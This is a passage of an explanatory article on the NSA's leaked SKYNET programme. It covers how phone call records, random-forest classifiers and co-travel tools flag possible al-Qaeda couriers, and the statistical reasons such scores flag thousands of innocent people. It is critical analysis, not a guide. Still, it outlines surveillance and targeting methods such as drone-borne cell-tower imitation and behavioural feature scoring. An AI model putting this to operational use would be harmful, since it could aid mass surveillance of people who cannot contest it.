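# Finding Drone Targets from Mobile Phone Metadata with Machine Learning

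## From a phone record to a drone strike

Mobile phone metadata is data about a communication (who called whom, when, for how long, through which cell tower) but not its content. Intelligence agencies collect it in bulk, and the United States has used it to help find people whom it then killed with armed drones. In the most ambitious form of the practice, a machine-learning program searches the records of a whole population for people who use their phones the way known militants do, and flags them for closer surveillance. It is hard to establish how often people flagged this way have become targets. Judging the evidence requires knowing what phone companies store and how armed forces use a phone number to locate and strike someone.

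### What the network records

Whenever someone makes a call, sends a text or opens a data connection, the phone company's network writes a call detail record, mainly for billing. The sample record in *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017) has fields for the calling and called numbers, the time, type and duration of the event, the caller's cell tower, and two codes that identify the SIM card and the handset.

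The location in such a record is the tower's. In a dense city, that narrows the phone's position to an area of about 100 by 100 metres, according to *Leveraging Mobile Phone Data for Migration Flows* (2021). In the countryside, one tower can cover so much ground that a person travels all day without appearing to move. The UN Committee of Experts on Big Data's *Data Quality and Characteristics*, a chapter of a 2026 handbook for official statisticians, warns that a phone lying still may also switch back and forth between overlapping towers, which leaves a record of journeys that nobody made.

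Billing records also cover only the moments when a phone is in use. The visitor location register, a network database, covers every phone on the network, including idle ones. But *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (2018) points out that it holds only each phone's current area, so anyone who wants a history has to copy it in real time. Signalling data, the technical traffic between handset and network, can give a position every few seconds or minutes. It also shows when a phone powers on or off, as the handbook's chapter on *Planning a Mobile Phone Data Initiative* explains.

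These records identify a subscription by its phone number, a SIM card by its IMSI and a handset by its IMEI, but they have no field for the person using the phone. Putting a new SIM into an old phone changes the number and the IMSI but not the IMEI, and lending the phone to someone else changes none of the three. Surveillance agencies call any such identifier a selector, and a tasked selector is one they have already put under surveillance. The US National Security Agency (NSA) counts a target with four selectors as one target, and two targets who share a selector as two, according to its *Transparency Report* (2016). An agency can count this way only if it already knows who uses the phone. For everyone else in a bulk collection, it is an assumption that each selector corresponds to one person. The UN Committee of Experts on Big Data tells statisticians to test this assumption, because people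 own several SIMs, swap them and share handsets.

### One phone through the targeting cycle

American special operations forces organise their manhunts around a cycle called "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze", or F3EA. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008), written by three serving officers, describes the cycle from the experience of task forces in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2004 and 2007. (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.) The enemy was hard to find because he looked like everyone else. A drone's camera can watch one house for days, but its field of view is too narrow for searching a province, so somebody has to tell the crew where to point it. The officers call such a lead a "start point", and they say informants and intercepted signals supply many of them. Even with good leads the work was slow. More than 600 hours of surveillance preceded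 the airstrike that killed the insurgent leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi.

In this invented example, a man who drives goods between two towns has a phone whose number ends in 417. He bought the SIM at a market stall and put it into a handset that used to be his brother's.

In the *find* stage, the agency needs a reason to look at 417. The reason might be an informant's tip, an entry in the address book of a captured phone, or a program's ranking of every number in the region by how closely it resembles the phones of known couriers. In the last two cases, **the candidate came from phone data**. Analysts study where 417 travels and whom it calls, decide that it deserves attention, and task it.

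In the *fix* stage, phone data **locates the device**. A drone flies to the area that tower records suggest, and equipment on board narrows down the phone's position until the crew can pick out one truck. Flynn and colleagues want intelligence sources to corroborate one another because each has limits. Signals intelligence can locate a target without establishing who he is, video can follow him without identifying him, and an informant may know what he intends but not where he is.

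In the *finish* stage, soldiers raid the place or a missile hits the truck. The officers normally preferred capture, because prisoners can be questioned. After a missile strike, someone has to work out whether it killed the right man. Phone data again helps **confirm who was hit**, because 417 has gone silent. The Intercept, an American news site that has published many leaked documents on drone warfare, explains the operators' slang. A "touchdown" means that the strike or raid neutralised the target's phone, and a "jackpot" means that it killed the intended person. If the driver's brother had borrowed both the truck and the phone that morning, the strike would have been a touchdown but not a jackpot, and the lost signal would have looked the same to the operators.

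*Exploit and analyze.* Troops search the site, question prisoners, and go through documents, computers and phones for new start points. Flynn and colleagues regard this as the main effort because it supplies the leads for the next round. A mistake can also carry over into that round. If 417 was the wrong phone, or if someone other than the target had it, its contacts may still become the next people to watch.

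Permission to strike was a separate process. The Intercept obtained a Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, which includes a slide showing two steps. First, intelligence staff built a case against an individual, summarised it on a "baseball card" and sent it up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense, ultimately to the president. Then the task force had 60 days to hit the target, with further approvals needed for the strike itself. Under the rules in the study, the task force needed "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing to contradict them. This did not check whether the man belonged on the list, which was decided in the first step, known as target development. The slide does not cover target generation, the earlier stage in which he first came to notice.

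### Chaining, scoring and locating

Public argument about phone metadata tends to run together three techniques that start from different information and go wrong in different ways.

*Contact chaining* starts from a known number and follows its calls outward. In an example from the NSA, an analyst learns that a suspected terrorist uses a number with a Washington area code. That number has called one in Maryland, which is one hop away, and the Maryland number has called another, which is two hops away. When the agency published this example in 2016, the USA FREEDOM Act governed such requests to American phone companies. It normally required a court to approve the starting number in advance, and it limited the chain to two hops. Chaining needs no machine learning. Its typical error is to cast suspicion on people merely because they are in contact with a militant, such as a pharmacist or an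 aunt. It also cannot find someone who has had no direct or indirect contact with a known number.

*Behavioural scoring* starts from a pattern and checks everyone against it. In 2012, NSA staff tested a program for finding couriers among some 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan. In slides made public by The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), they stressed that they were looking for "different people using phones in similar ways", without chaining from known numbers. A man with no link to any suspect can score high because of where he travels and when he switches off his phone.

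*Live geolocation* starts from a selector that the agency has already chosen and finds where that device is now. Equipment on a circling drone can imitate a cell tower, so that the phone connects to it and reveals its position. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* that an obvious countermeasure is to turn the phone off or keep trading SIM cards with colleagues. Geolocation involves some serious mathematics, but that mathematics doesn't help determine whether the phone's user is a militant.

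Only behavioural scoring is machine-learning target generation in the strict sense, because it is the only method in which a program learns from examples and proposes people whom nobody had a prior reason to examine. Confusing the methods matters in law as well as in journalism. Electrospaces, a blog about signals intelligence, argues that the American appeals court in *United States v. Moalin* missed the difference between extensive data mining and the much more restricted practice of chaining. In practice, though, agencies can combine the methods. A companion set of NSA slides, also from The Intercept, suggests looking for people who fit a travel profile and are also one or two hops from a suspect, with a "human in the loop" to evaluate the results.

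The scoring program is a classifier. Suppose analysts have twenty phones that they believe belong to couriers, and they draw ten thousand others at random and assume those are ordinary. For each of these labelled examples, they turn months of records into a few dozen numbers, called features, such as how many towers the phone touched in a week, what share of its calls were incoming, how many nights it spent away from its usual tower, and how often its SIM moved to another handset. The program looks for the combination of features that best separates the twenty from the ten thousand. It then computes the same features for every phone in the country, scores each phone by how closely it resembles the couriers' phones, and sorts the list. Analysts read from the top or set a cut-off. A stricter cut-off raises the miss rate, which is the share of real couriers the program fails to flag, but lowers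 the false alarm rate, which is the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. Across millions of phones, even a very low false alarm rate produces a long list of innocent people. Some phones will rank highest even if the country has no couriers, because the score measures only resemblance. It can't be read as the probability that a phone's owner is a courier unless someone has separately calibrated it.

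Phone records can be combined with other data. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, the monitoring group Airwars tells a fictional story in which a military uses call records, social media and face-recognition cameras to give residents risk scores from 1 to 10. An analyst has three minutes to review a man who scored 7. Airwars writes that advanced militaries now use the technology it describes, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but the story itself is not evidence about any real strike.

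### Strikes on people and strikes on patterns

A personality strike targets someone whose identity the attackers think they know, while a signature strike targets unknown people because their behaviour fits a pattern. American officials said in 2012 that President Obama had approved strikes on unknown people in Yemen. They called these "terror attack disruption strikes" and, The Intercept reports, described them as more constrained than the CIA's signature strikes in Pakistan. According to Mother Jones (2015), the strikes targeted patterns of behaviour rather than people known to US intelligence.

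Signature strikes and algorithms both work from patterns, but a signature strike needs no software beyond a video link. For example, an officer might watch unknown men load a truck at a suspected camp and order an attack on that basis. A personality strike, meanwhile, can begin with a classifier. Suppose the program ranks 417 near the top of its list and analysts find the name of the phone's user. They write up a baseball card, the president approves it, and a drone kills the driver. This would count as a personality strike, although analysts learned his name only because of a statistical resemblance. Counts of each type of strike therefore cannot show how many began with an algorithm.

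### "We kill people based on metadata"

The best-known sentence on the subject comes from Michael Hayden, a retired general who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and the CIA from 2006 to 2009. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University on 1 April 2014, he discussed privacy and the NSA with David Cole, a professor of constitutional law at Georgetown. The year before, former contractor Edward Snowden had exposed the agency's collection of Americans' phone records. Cole quoted Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content", according to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*. In the version printed in ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), Hayden called this description "absolutely correct" and added, "We kill people based on metadata, but that's not what we do with this ..."

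People usually leave out the second half of the quotation. Hayden was defending the domestic programme, and his defence relied on the difference between chaining and pattern analysis. He said the agency kept the American records in a "lockbox", consulted them when it had a number with a terrorist connection, and did not use them to map people's social networks or "patterns of behavior". *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security* (Jeffery, 2014), a student reporter's account of the event, gives his figures as 288 such queries and more than 6,000 linked American numbers, or about 21 for each starting number.

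The remark is evidence only that metadata contributes to decisions to kill. The speaker had led both agencies and had no obvious reason to invent the claim, but he did not say at which point metadata contributes. His words are consistent with a strike in which informants named the target and the phone only showed where he was, and equally with a strike on someone an algorithm had picked out. He also did not say that metadata was ever the sole basis for a strike. He had left government three years before the NSA staff presented their courier test, so his remark is weak evidence that the test was used. The reporting closest in time suggests that metadata was used to locate targets. Two months before the debate, a former drone operator for the military's Joint Special Operations Command told The Intercept (2014) that commanders ordered strikes based on the activity and location of the phone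 a person was believed to be using, without agents on the ground to confirm who held it.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Governments that run these programmes do not publish their error rates and seldom explain individual deaths. The NSA declined to comment on the 2014 report. The Pentagon and the National Security Council declined to answer detailed questions about the study of Yemen and Somalia. The Intercept notes that the United States almost never acknowledges individual operations in either country. Outsiders often cannot establish who was killed, let alone which intelligence first drew attention to them.

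So the case has to rest on several kinds of partial evidence. In leaked slides, the developers of one algorithm describe its test results. Probability theory shows what such results imply for a whole population. Academic researchers have published work, which others can check, on how much phone records reveal about a person. Military documents, journalists and human rights groups have recorded strikes and counted the dead, and a few insiders have described the work, mostly anonymously. Experiments on volunteers and professionals test whether human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, since agencies usually cite human review as the safeguard. The leaked documents don't cover the step between the NSA's slides, which end with a ranked list of phones, and the Pentagon's chart, which begins with a person against whom someone is already building a case.

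## The NSA's leaked test of a courier-finding algorithm

The ranked list of phones came from SKYNET, an NSA programme that searched Pakistani phone records for suspicious patterns of travel and calling. Edward Snowden's leak included two slide decks about it, which The Intercept published in May 2015. One, dated 5 June 2012, reports an experiment in finding couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. The other is an overview of the whole system and contains travel data from November 2011. Both are terse briefings for colleagues, and some of the most important numbers only make sense after some arithmetic.

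The NSA had good reason to be interested in couriers, who may well leave call records even when the leaders whose messages they carry never use a phone. The Intercept notes that the CIA had used calling patterns to track an al-Qaeda courier and identify Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan.

### From the phone companies to the analysts

SKYNET used call detail records, which the NSA acquired in bulk from major Pakistani phone companies through a channel code-named DEMONSPIT. The slides don't explain how the agency got the records, so it is unclear whether the companies cooperated. Another system converted the records to a standard format and passed them to several of the agency's computing clusters. Five NSA organisations from the signals intelligence, research and technology directorates worked on the programme, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners.

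An early part of the overview deck gives a rough outline of a courier's weekly route, "as described by the targets". The staff turned such knowledge into questions that a computer could answer from millions of records. They asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller phoned on arrival, and who left the area shortly afterwards.

To these travel questions they added a set of behaviours that might point to someone avoiding surveillance:

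- using the phone very little, or only for incoming calls
- swapping SIM cards or handsets "excessively"
- frequently switching the phone off

Visits to airports, overnight trips and travel on particular days of the week could add detail to the profile. All of these have innocent explanations. People short of money let others pay for the call, and phones go dead where there is no electricity. The invented driver whose number ends in 417 would already match part of the profile.

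The same list includes "courier machine learning models," so the classifier that made SKYNET famous was one of several inputs. Most of SKYNET consisted of rules that analysts wrote by hand.

The automated stage produced reports for analysts. One sample covers travel between Peshawar and Lahore from 1 to 4 November 2011. For each phone, it lists the number, the SIM, the sequence of places visited, any contacts already under surveillance and the behaviours that attracted attention. One entry describes a little-used phone that had few contacts and handled only text messages and calls of zero duration.

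In the next step, which the staff called "analytic triage", a "human in the loop" was to "evaluate, add value, prioritize". This analyst looked for common routes and meeting places, ran "cell soaks" on those places (apparently a search for every phone recorded there at the relevant time), and checked the resulting phones for shared contacts and shared handsets. The analyst then repeated the procedure with the new phones and compared them with known and suspected selectors. The analyst also looked for "sidekicks", pairs of phones that travelled to the destination together.

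This gives people a real role, but most of the listed steps use more phone metadata. An analyst who follows them can discover that a suspicious phone is often in the same place as another phone. These steps won't reveal that the suspicious phone's owner sells carpets, unless someone has already recorded this elsewhere.

### Seven phones and a hundred thousand strangers

The June 2012 experiment tested the classifier separately from the hand-written rules. The staff were given seven pairs of phone numbers and SIMs that supposedly belonged to couriers, and they wanted to find others who "behave similarly" among the 55 million selectors. That set excluded any phone seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. The slides contain no explanation of how anyone knew that the seven pairs belonged to couriers.

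The team reduced each phone's records to 80 features. Only a few are identifiable, such as the number of different cell towers a phone used and its average number of incoming voice calls per day. The couriers' phones used more towers than typical Pakistani phones. A diagram grouped phones by their similarity on all 80 features, and the al-Qaeda phones "mostly" stayed together. Swapping SIM cards and turning phones off may have been among the 80, but the overview deck lists them as separate checks.

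The team had only seven courier phones, too few to set some aside permanently for testing, so it used a standard method called cross-validation. It removed one courier phone, trained the program on the other six, and then checked how highly the program scored the removed phone compared with randomly chosen Pakistani phones. It repeated this for each of the seven. The tested phone had to be left out of training because a program can easily identify an example it was trained on.

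The staff assumed that every randomly chosen phone belonged to a nontarget. The random sample might have included an unknown courier, but couriers are so rare that this would hardly have changed the results. An error among the seven phones labeled as couriers' is more worrying, because a single wrong label would make one seventh of the courier examples wrong.

Their first method treated each phone as a point on a graph with one axis for each feature, such as towers visited or incoming calls. It averaged the points for the known couriers to find their **centroid**, then scored every other phone by its distance from the centroid. The team tried this with raw features and with normalised ones, which are rescaled so that a feature measured in hundreds doesn't outweigh one measured in fractions.

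Averaging loses a lot of information. Suppose some couriers make long weekly trips and hardly call anyone, while others stay in one city and receive many calls. The average courier then travels a moderate amount and receives a moderate number of calls, a profile that fits many ordinary people but none of these couriers.

A **random forest** can handle such cases. It consists of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. A tree might check whether a phone touched more than 40 towers in a week and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the examples and considers random subsets of the features, so the trees make somewhat different mistakes. The share of trees that vote "courier" can serve as the phone's score. In the NSA's test, the forest learned to distinguish the six remaining couriers from 100,000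 random selectors, which represented other Pakistanis.

To get more training examples, the team then searched Anchory, a collection of intelligence reports, for reports from a particular NSA office that contained the word "courier", and extracted the selectors from them. It kept only the mobile phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

The main results, from the NSA slides, are below. The false alarm rates and mean reciprocal ranks come from the test with 100,000 phones, and the counts of tasked selectors come from running the program on all 55 million.

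| Training examples | Method and features | False alarm rate when the program misses half the couriers | Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | Already tasked, among the first 500 | Already tasked, among the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 (simulated) | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
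| Known couriers | Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers plus selectors from reports | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

"Outgoing features" presumably means features computed from outgoing communications, though the slides don't define the term.

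### Reading the results

The centroid was close to useless. To catch half of the couriers, its better version had to flag a fifth of everyone else, and its worse version did little better than a random order. Earlier experiments had looked more promising, with an equal error rate (the error rate at the cut-off where the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same) of 10 to 20 percent. Performance became "much worse" when the staff compared the couriers with phones that had been seen in Pakistan, had never left the region and did not belong to the United States or its four closest intelligence partners. The false alarm rate therefore depends on which phones the couriers are compared with, since a courier is easier to tell apart from foreigners passing through than from Pakistani lorry drivers.

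The random forest was far better. In a test with 100,000 ordinary phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent means about 180 false alarms, and 0.008 percent means about eight. But both results came with a 50 percent miss rate. The team acknowledged this on the slide, which said its algorithms achieved very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

A miss rate of exactly 50 percent is also impossible with seven couriers, since finding three gives 57 percent and finding four gives 43 percent. The false alarm rate reported for a 50 percent miss rate therefore depends on how one or two phones in the middle of the group ranked. If one of them had ranked differently, that rate could have been several times higher or lower.

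The mean reciprocal rank measures how close the couriers come to the top of the list. For each held-out courier, the calculation takes one divided by its position. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. Then it averages the results:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r₇) / 7

A higher value is better, so the additional training data made this measure worse, lowering it from 1/9.9 to 1/14, although the false alarm rate fell by a factor of more than 20.

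The two measures moved in opposite directions, and an invented set of rankings shows how this could happen. If the original forest had ranked its best four couriers 2nd, 6th, 30th and 181st, with the others far behind, the mean reciprocal rank would be 1/9.9, and about 180 strangers would rank above the fourth courier. If the retrained forest had ranked four couriers 9th in their separate tests and a fifth 18th, the mean reciprocal rank would be 1/14, with only eight strangers above the fourth. The middle of the group would have improved greatly, while the best-placed courier slipped from 2nd to 9th. An analyst with time to check only the first five names would prefer the original version.

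A single courier dropping from second place to third would also account for most of the difference. Multiplying each average by seven gives a total of about 0.71 before retraining and 0.50 after it, and such a drop would lower the total by about 0.17. If both averages cover all seven couriers, neither version ranked any of them first, because a first place alone would add 1 to the total.

The team listed the false alarm rate of 0.008 percent and a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10 on its concluding slide. These were the better results from two different versions, and no single version achieved both.

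### What the top 500 contained

When the staff ran the program on 55 million selectors, nobody knew which ones belonged to couriers, so they instead counted how many high-ranking selectors the NSA had already tasked. The retrained forest put 21 tasked selectors in the top 500, including six in the top 100. A random order would have put an average of 0.13 in the top 100, so the team reported a "46x improvement". The "7x improvement" for the original forest is based on one phone.

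This is evidence that the program had found a real pattern, since a phone near the top of the list was much more likely than a random phone to be one that interested the NSA. But the NSA's interest in a phone is weak evidence that its user is a courier. The part of the list visible on the slide includes supposed al-Qaeda and Taliban affiliates, according to The Intercept, but also members of Inter-Services Intelligence, Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". If these people travel a lot and are careful with their phones, a courier detector may rank them highly even if they don't carry messages.

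Another problem is that part of the jump from five tasked selectors to 21 may have come from counting phones the program had been trained on. The new training examples came from intelligence reports, and the NSA had probably tasked many of the phones mentioned in them. A random forest tends to give very high scores to its own training examples, and the slides don't indicate whether the staff removed them before counting. The staff had also selected the new examples for their "interesting" travel, so the program was bound to learn that interesting travel was a sign of a courier.

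Among the other 479 phones, the team reported finding "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". Finding such phones was the purpose of the exercise, since an agency doesn't need an algorithm to find phones it is already watching. The slides contain no follow-up on whether any of them belonged to a courier. The team called the findings preliminary, wrote that much remained to be done, and described the number of tasked selectors as "hopefully indicative" of performance "in the wild".

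### Ahmad Zaidan

The highest-scoring selector that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. One slide names him, shows his photograph, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood. It also notes that he "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son and received taped messages that al-Qaeda wanted broadcast, including a cassette handed to him in 2002 by a man with a half-covered face. A reporter on this beat could move and call like a courier, since he had to visit the same cities and deal with some of the same people. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who also interviewed bin Laden, called him "a first class journalist" and said that any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would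 be suspect by that standard.

Letters found in bin Laden's house also suggest that Zaidan dealt with al-Qaeda as a journalist. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to obtain "brother Ahmad Zaydan's" questions for a planned documentary, and worried that the Americans might be monitoring Zaidan without his knowledge. The Intercept concluded from the files that al-Qaeda members saw him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with.

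The algorithm detected that Zaidan's phone behaved like a courier's, but the accusation of membership came from somewhere else. The slide includes his identification number in the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, a US government database of more than a million names, so officials had apparently opened a file on him before the program scored his phone. They declined to explain why. The common account, that an algorithm mistook a reporter for a terrorist, is therefore not quite right.

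The case is still a bad sign for the system as a whole. The staff had a top-scoring phone and a watch-list entry that seemed to support each other, and they presented the match as a finding. But Zaidan's job was to meet militants, and that could innocently explain both the score and the watch-list entry. If it does, the match is much weaker evidence than it seemed.

In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, Zaidan pointed out that he had published his interviews and lived openly in Islamabad, where American officials could have asked him. He feared the label would make him a target: "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you." He later sued the US government.

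### Searching for travelling companions

Besides SKYNET, the NSA tried to find people through their movements with a set of tools known as CO-TRAVELER, which the Washington Post revealed in December 2013. *NSA tracks billions of cellphones daily* (Dozier, 2013) described the tools as a single powerful program.

The NSA's internal survey *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012) instead covers about a dozen separate tools from different teams, including an Australian one. Some tools were already available to analysts, others were still being tested, and the developers of at least one had stopped work on it.

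Most of these tools start from a chosen phone and look for others that were in the same places at about the same times. One version gives a pair of phones a point whenever they appear in the same area within an hour, and half a point if the gap is one to two hours. Several of the tools shared data with SKYNET, and the NSA's research directorate worked on both.

A search for people who travel together also finds strangers on the same bus. The survey distinguishes this "incidental" co-travel from travel by people with a real connection, but it also records a warning against excluding seemingly incidental companions, because analysts might be unaware of the relationship. Following that warning makes it hard to remove anyone from the list. The Australian tool was tested on 16 billion location records, and the test was reported as a success because the tool found more candidates than a search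 of meeting places alone. The survey doesn't report how many of them were real companions.

Its author, writing in October 2012, four months after the courier experiment, suggested asking an independent organisation to compare the tools on a common dataset with known correct answers. So the NSA apparently had no common measure of accuracy for this family of tools.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

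In February 2016 the computer scientist Christian Grothoff and the journalist J.M. Porup published "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people" in Ars Technica. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises their case that drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, that the US government had classified most of them as extremists, and that they might have been innocent. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told them that a flaw in how the NSA trained the algorithm made its results "ridiculously optimistic".

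Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the program looked for couriers as intelligence leads, and that there was no evidence that its output went onto a kill list. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, welcomed the correction, observing that most readers of the original article would conclude that flawed algorithms were directing "killer robots".

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the method may have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis. That is plausible for a program that scores 55 million phones, depending on where analysts set the cut-off. Thousands of deaths would also require the NSA to have adopted the program, analysts to have accepted its suggestions, and other officials to have approved and carried out strikes on those people. The slides contain no evidence that any of these steps happened. They don't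 mention drones or strikes, and the only action they discuss is surveillance.

The dates are also a problem for Grothoff and Porup. The death toll they cite starts in 2004, but the courier model was still producing "preliminary" results in June 2012. They suggested that development might have begun as early as 2007, because one of the decks is marked "20070108".

That marking almost certainly gives the date of the NSA's classification manual. According to NSA (2013), the manual issued that year replaced one dated 8 January 2007. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Derivative classification*, the "Derived From" line identifies the source or guide behind a classification and gives that guide's date, which explains why the old date would appear on newer documents. The marking can therefore mislead readers about when a document was written. *The New NSA Classification Manual* (2005), an article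 in the agency's internal newsletter SIDtoday, ran in February 2005, but its archived page is stamped with the manual's date of 8 January 2007.

The American Civil Liberties Union dates the overview deck from The Intercept to 8 January 2007, even though the deck contains phone records from November 2011. A university archive of the Snowden documents dates it to 2012, which fits its contents. SKYNET may have had earlier versions, but the marking is not evidence of them.

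Robbins's reading of the slides is therefore better. It also fits the programme's purpose, because a courier is often more useful alive. The CIA found bin Laden by following his courier, and would have lost that lead if it had killed the courier first.

Still, the lack of evidence that SKYNET fed a kill list does not prove that it didn't. The slides were by people developing the algorithm and were unlikely to record later strikes. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used information on the people SKYNET identified. A high score could also have started a case for a strike, as in the invented example of the driver, and the finished file might not mention the score.

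Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets on its own, and much more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources people used to make decisions. This seems the most reasonable guess about how the agencies normally worked, and it fits the overview deck, in which the courier model is one input to a report that an analyst then reads. But Just Security adds that nobody can know without more transparency about the drone programme.

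By June 2012 the NSA had Zaidan's probable phone, his photograph, a top score on a suspicious route and a label as a member of al-Qaeda. Three years later he was still Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. In his case, a high score and a watch-list number together did not lead to a successful strike, although a well-known journalist may have had protection that an unknown driver with the same score would have lacked.

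## Why a low error rate can still flag thousands of innocent people

Suppose the retrained courier program flags the driver whose number ends in 417. He may not be a courier, even though the program's false alarm rate was only 0.008 percent. That rate is the share of ordinary phones that the program flags. Anyone deciding what to do about the driver needs to know the program's precision, which is the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers. Precision depends on how many couriers there are to find.

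In a medical example from Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test wrongly reports it in 1 percent of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, about 11 test positive, but only one of them is ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 percent chance of having the disease. People who expect something closer to 99 percent ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy.

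### From error rates to precision

Take a search of N phones, of which couriers use C. A program with miss rate m and false alarm rate f flags C(1 − m) couriers' phones and (N − C)f others, so:

precision = C(1 − m) / [C(1 − m) + (N − C)f]

Most of the inputs come from the NSA's slides. N was 55 million, m was 50 percent, and f was 0.18 percent for the first random forest and 0.008 percent for the retrained one. The slides don't estimate C, so the table uses values of 100 and 1,000.

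| Couriers' phones among 55 million | False alarm rate | Couriers' phones flagged | Other phones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

With 100 couriers, the retrained program flags 88 people who aren't couriers for every courier it finds. A flag greatly raises the odds that a phone belongs to a courier, multiplying them by (1 − m)/f, which here is 0.5/0.00008, or 6,250. But the odds started at about 550,000 to 1 against, so after the flag they are still 88 to 1 against.

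Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov both give 99,000 false positives for the first version. The better version would produce about 4,400, which is 0.008 percent of the 55 million selectors the NSA scored. A figure of 15,000 has also circulated for the better version, but it is too high because it is roughly 0.008 percent of Pakistan's whole population, which Nextgov puts at about 182 million.

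Even that is a count of selectors, so a man with three SIMs could account for three of the false alarms.

Accuracy is an even less helpful measure. If 100 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers, a program that never flags anyone classifies 99.9998 percent of the phones correctly. A figure like the 90 percent accuracy reported for Israel's Lavender system means little unless we know what the testers counted.

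### Seven couriers and eight strangers

The table uses the NSA's rates as reported, although they are based on very few phones. The miss rate comes from seven couriers. If the program missed three of the seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true miss rate (roughly, the range of values that fit the result) runs from 10 to 82 percent. If it missed four, the interval runs from 18 to 90 percent. So we can learn little from the test about whether the program would find most couriers or very few.

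The false alarm rate rests on only about eight false alarms, even though the staff used 100,000 ordinary phones. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of eight is about 3.5 to 15.8, which scales to between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms across 55 million selectors.

That interval is still too narrow because it treats the cut-off as fixed, when its position depended on how the seven couriers happened to score. The chance that all seven would score on the same side of the true midpoint is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64, so the range from the best-scoring courier to the worst has about a 98 percent chance of containing the midpoint. Leaving out one courier at each end lowers the chance to 87.5 percent. Reaching the usual 95 percent would therefore require the false alarm rates at both extremes, and the slides include neither.

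The seven were the couriers the NSA had managed to identify, but all these calculations also assume that they were a random sample of al-Qaeda's couriers.

A larger sample of ordinary phones would have helped, and with 55 million available it would have been easy to get. If there are 100 couriers and the program misses half of them, the false alarm rate has to be about one in 1.1 million for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers. A test on 100,000 phones can't confirm a rate that low. Even if the program had flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 3 in 100,000, or about 1,650 false alarms across the country.

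### Was the test fair?

Patrick Ball, the data scientist who called the NSA's results "ridiculously optimistic", told Ars Technica that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the program on. If the NSA had used the same records for both, he said, its "assessment of the fit is completely bullshit". A random forest easily classifies its own training examples correctly, so such a test would reveal little about how it performs on new phones. This objection applies only if the NSA did reuse the records.

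The cross-validation described in the slides that The Intercept published largely resolves the complaint for the couriers. But the slides don't show that the seven pairs of phone numbers and SIMs belonged to seven different people. If one courier used two of the pairs, the program could have learned his habits from one and then identified him through the other.

The handling of the ordinary phones is much less clear. One slide mentions 100,000 random selectors in connection with learning to tell couriers from other Pakistanis, and the results table has a column for 100,000 "test selectors". These could be two separate samples or the same phones. If they were the same, the forest had been trained with those phones labeled as innocent, so it would have given them low scores. The false alarm rate on new phones would then be higher than 0.008 percent, perhaps much higher.

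The standard way to avoid this is to score each phone using only the trees trained without it. The staff could have done so because each tree's random sample leaves out roughly 37 percent of the examples. They could also have applied the same cut-off to all 55 million selectors and counted the flags, but the slides contain no such count. A total near 4,400 would have supported the published rate, while a total of 50,000 would have contradicted it.

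Ball was milder in his correspondence with SC Magazine. He called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. This version of his criticism is stronger because it holds however the staff handled the 100,000 phones. The slides show that the NSA had far too few couriers for a convincing test, though they don't prove that it tested the program on the same data used to train it.

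### Learning from suspects

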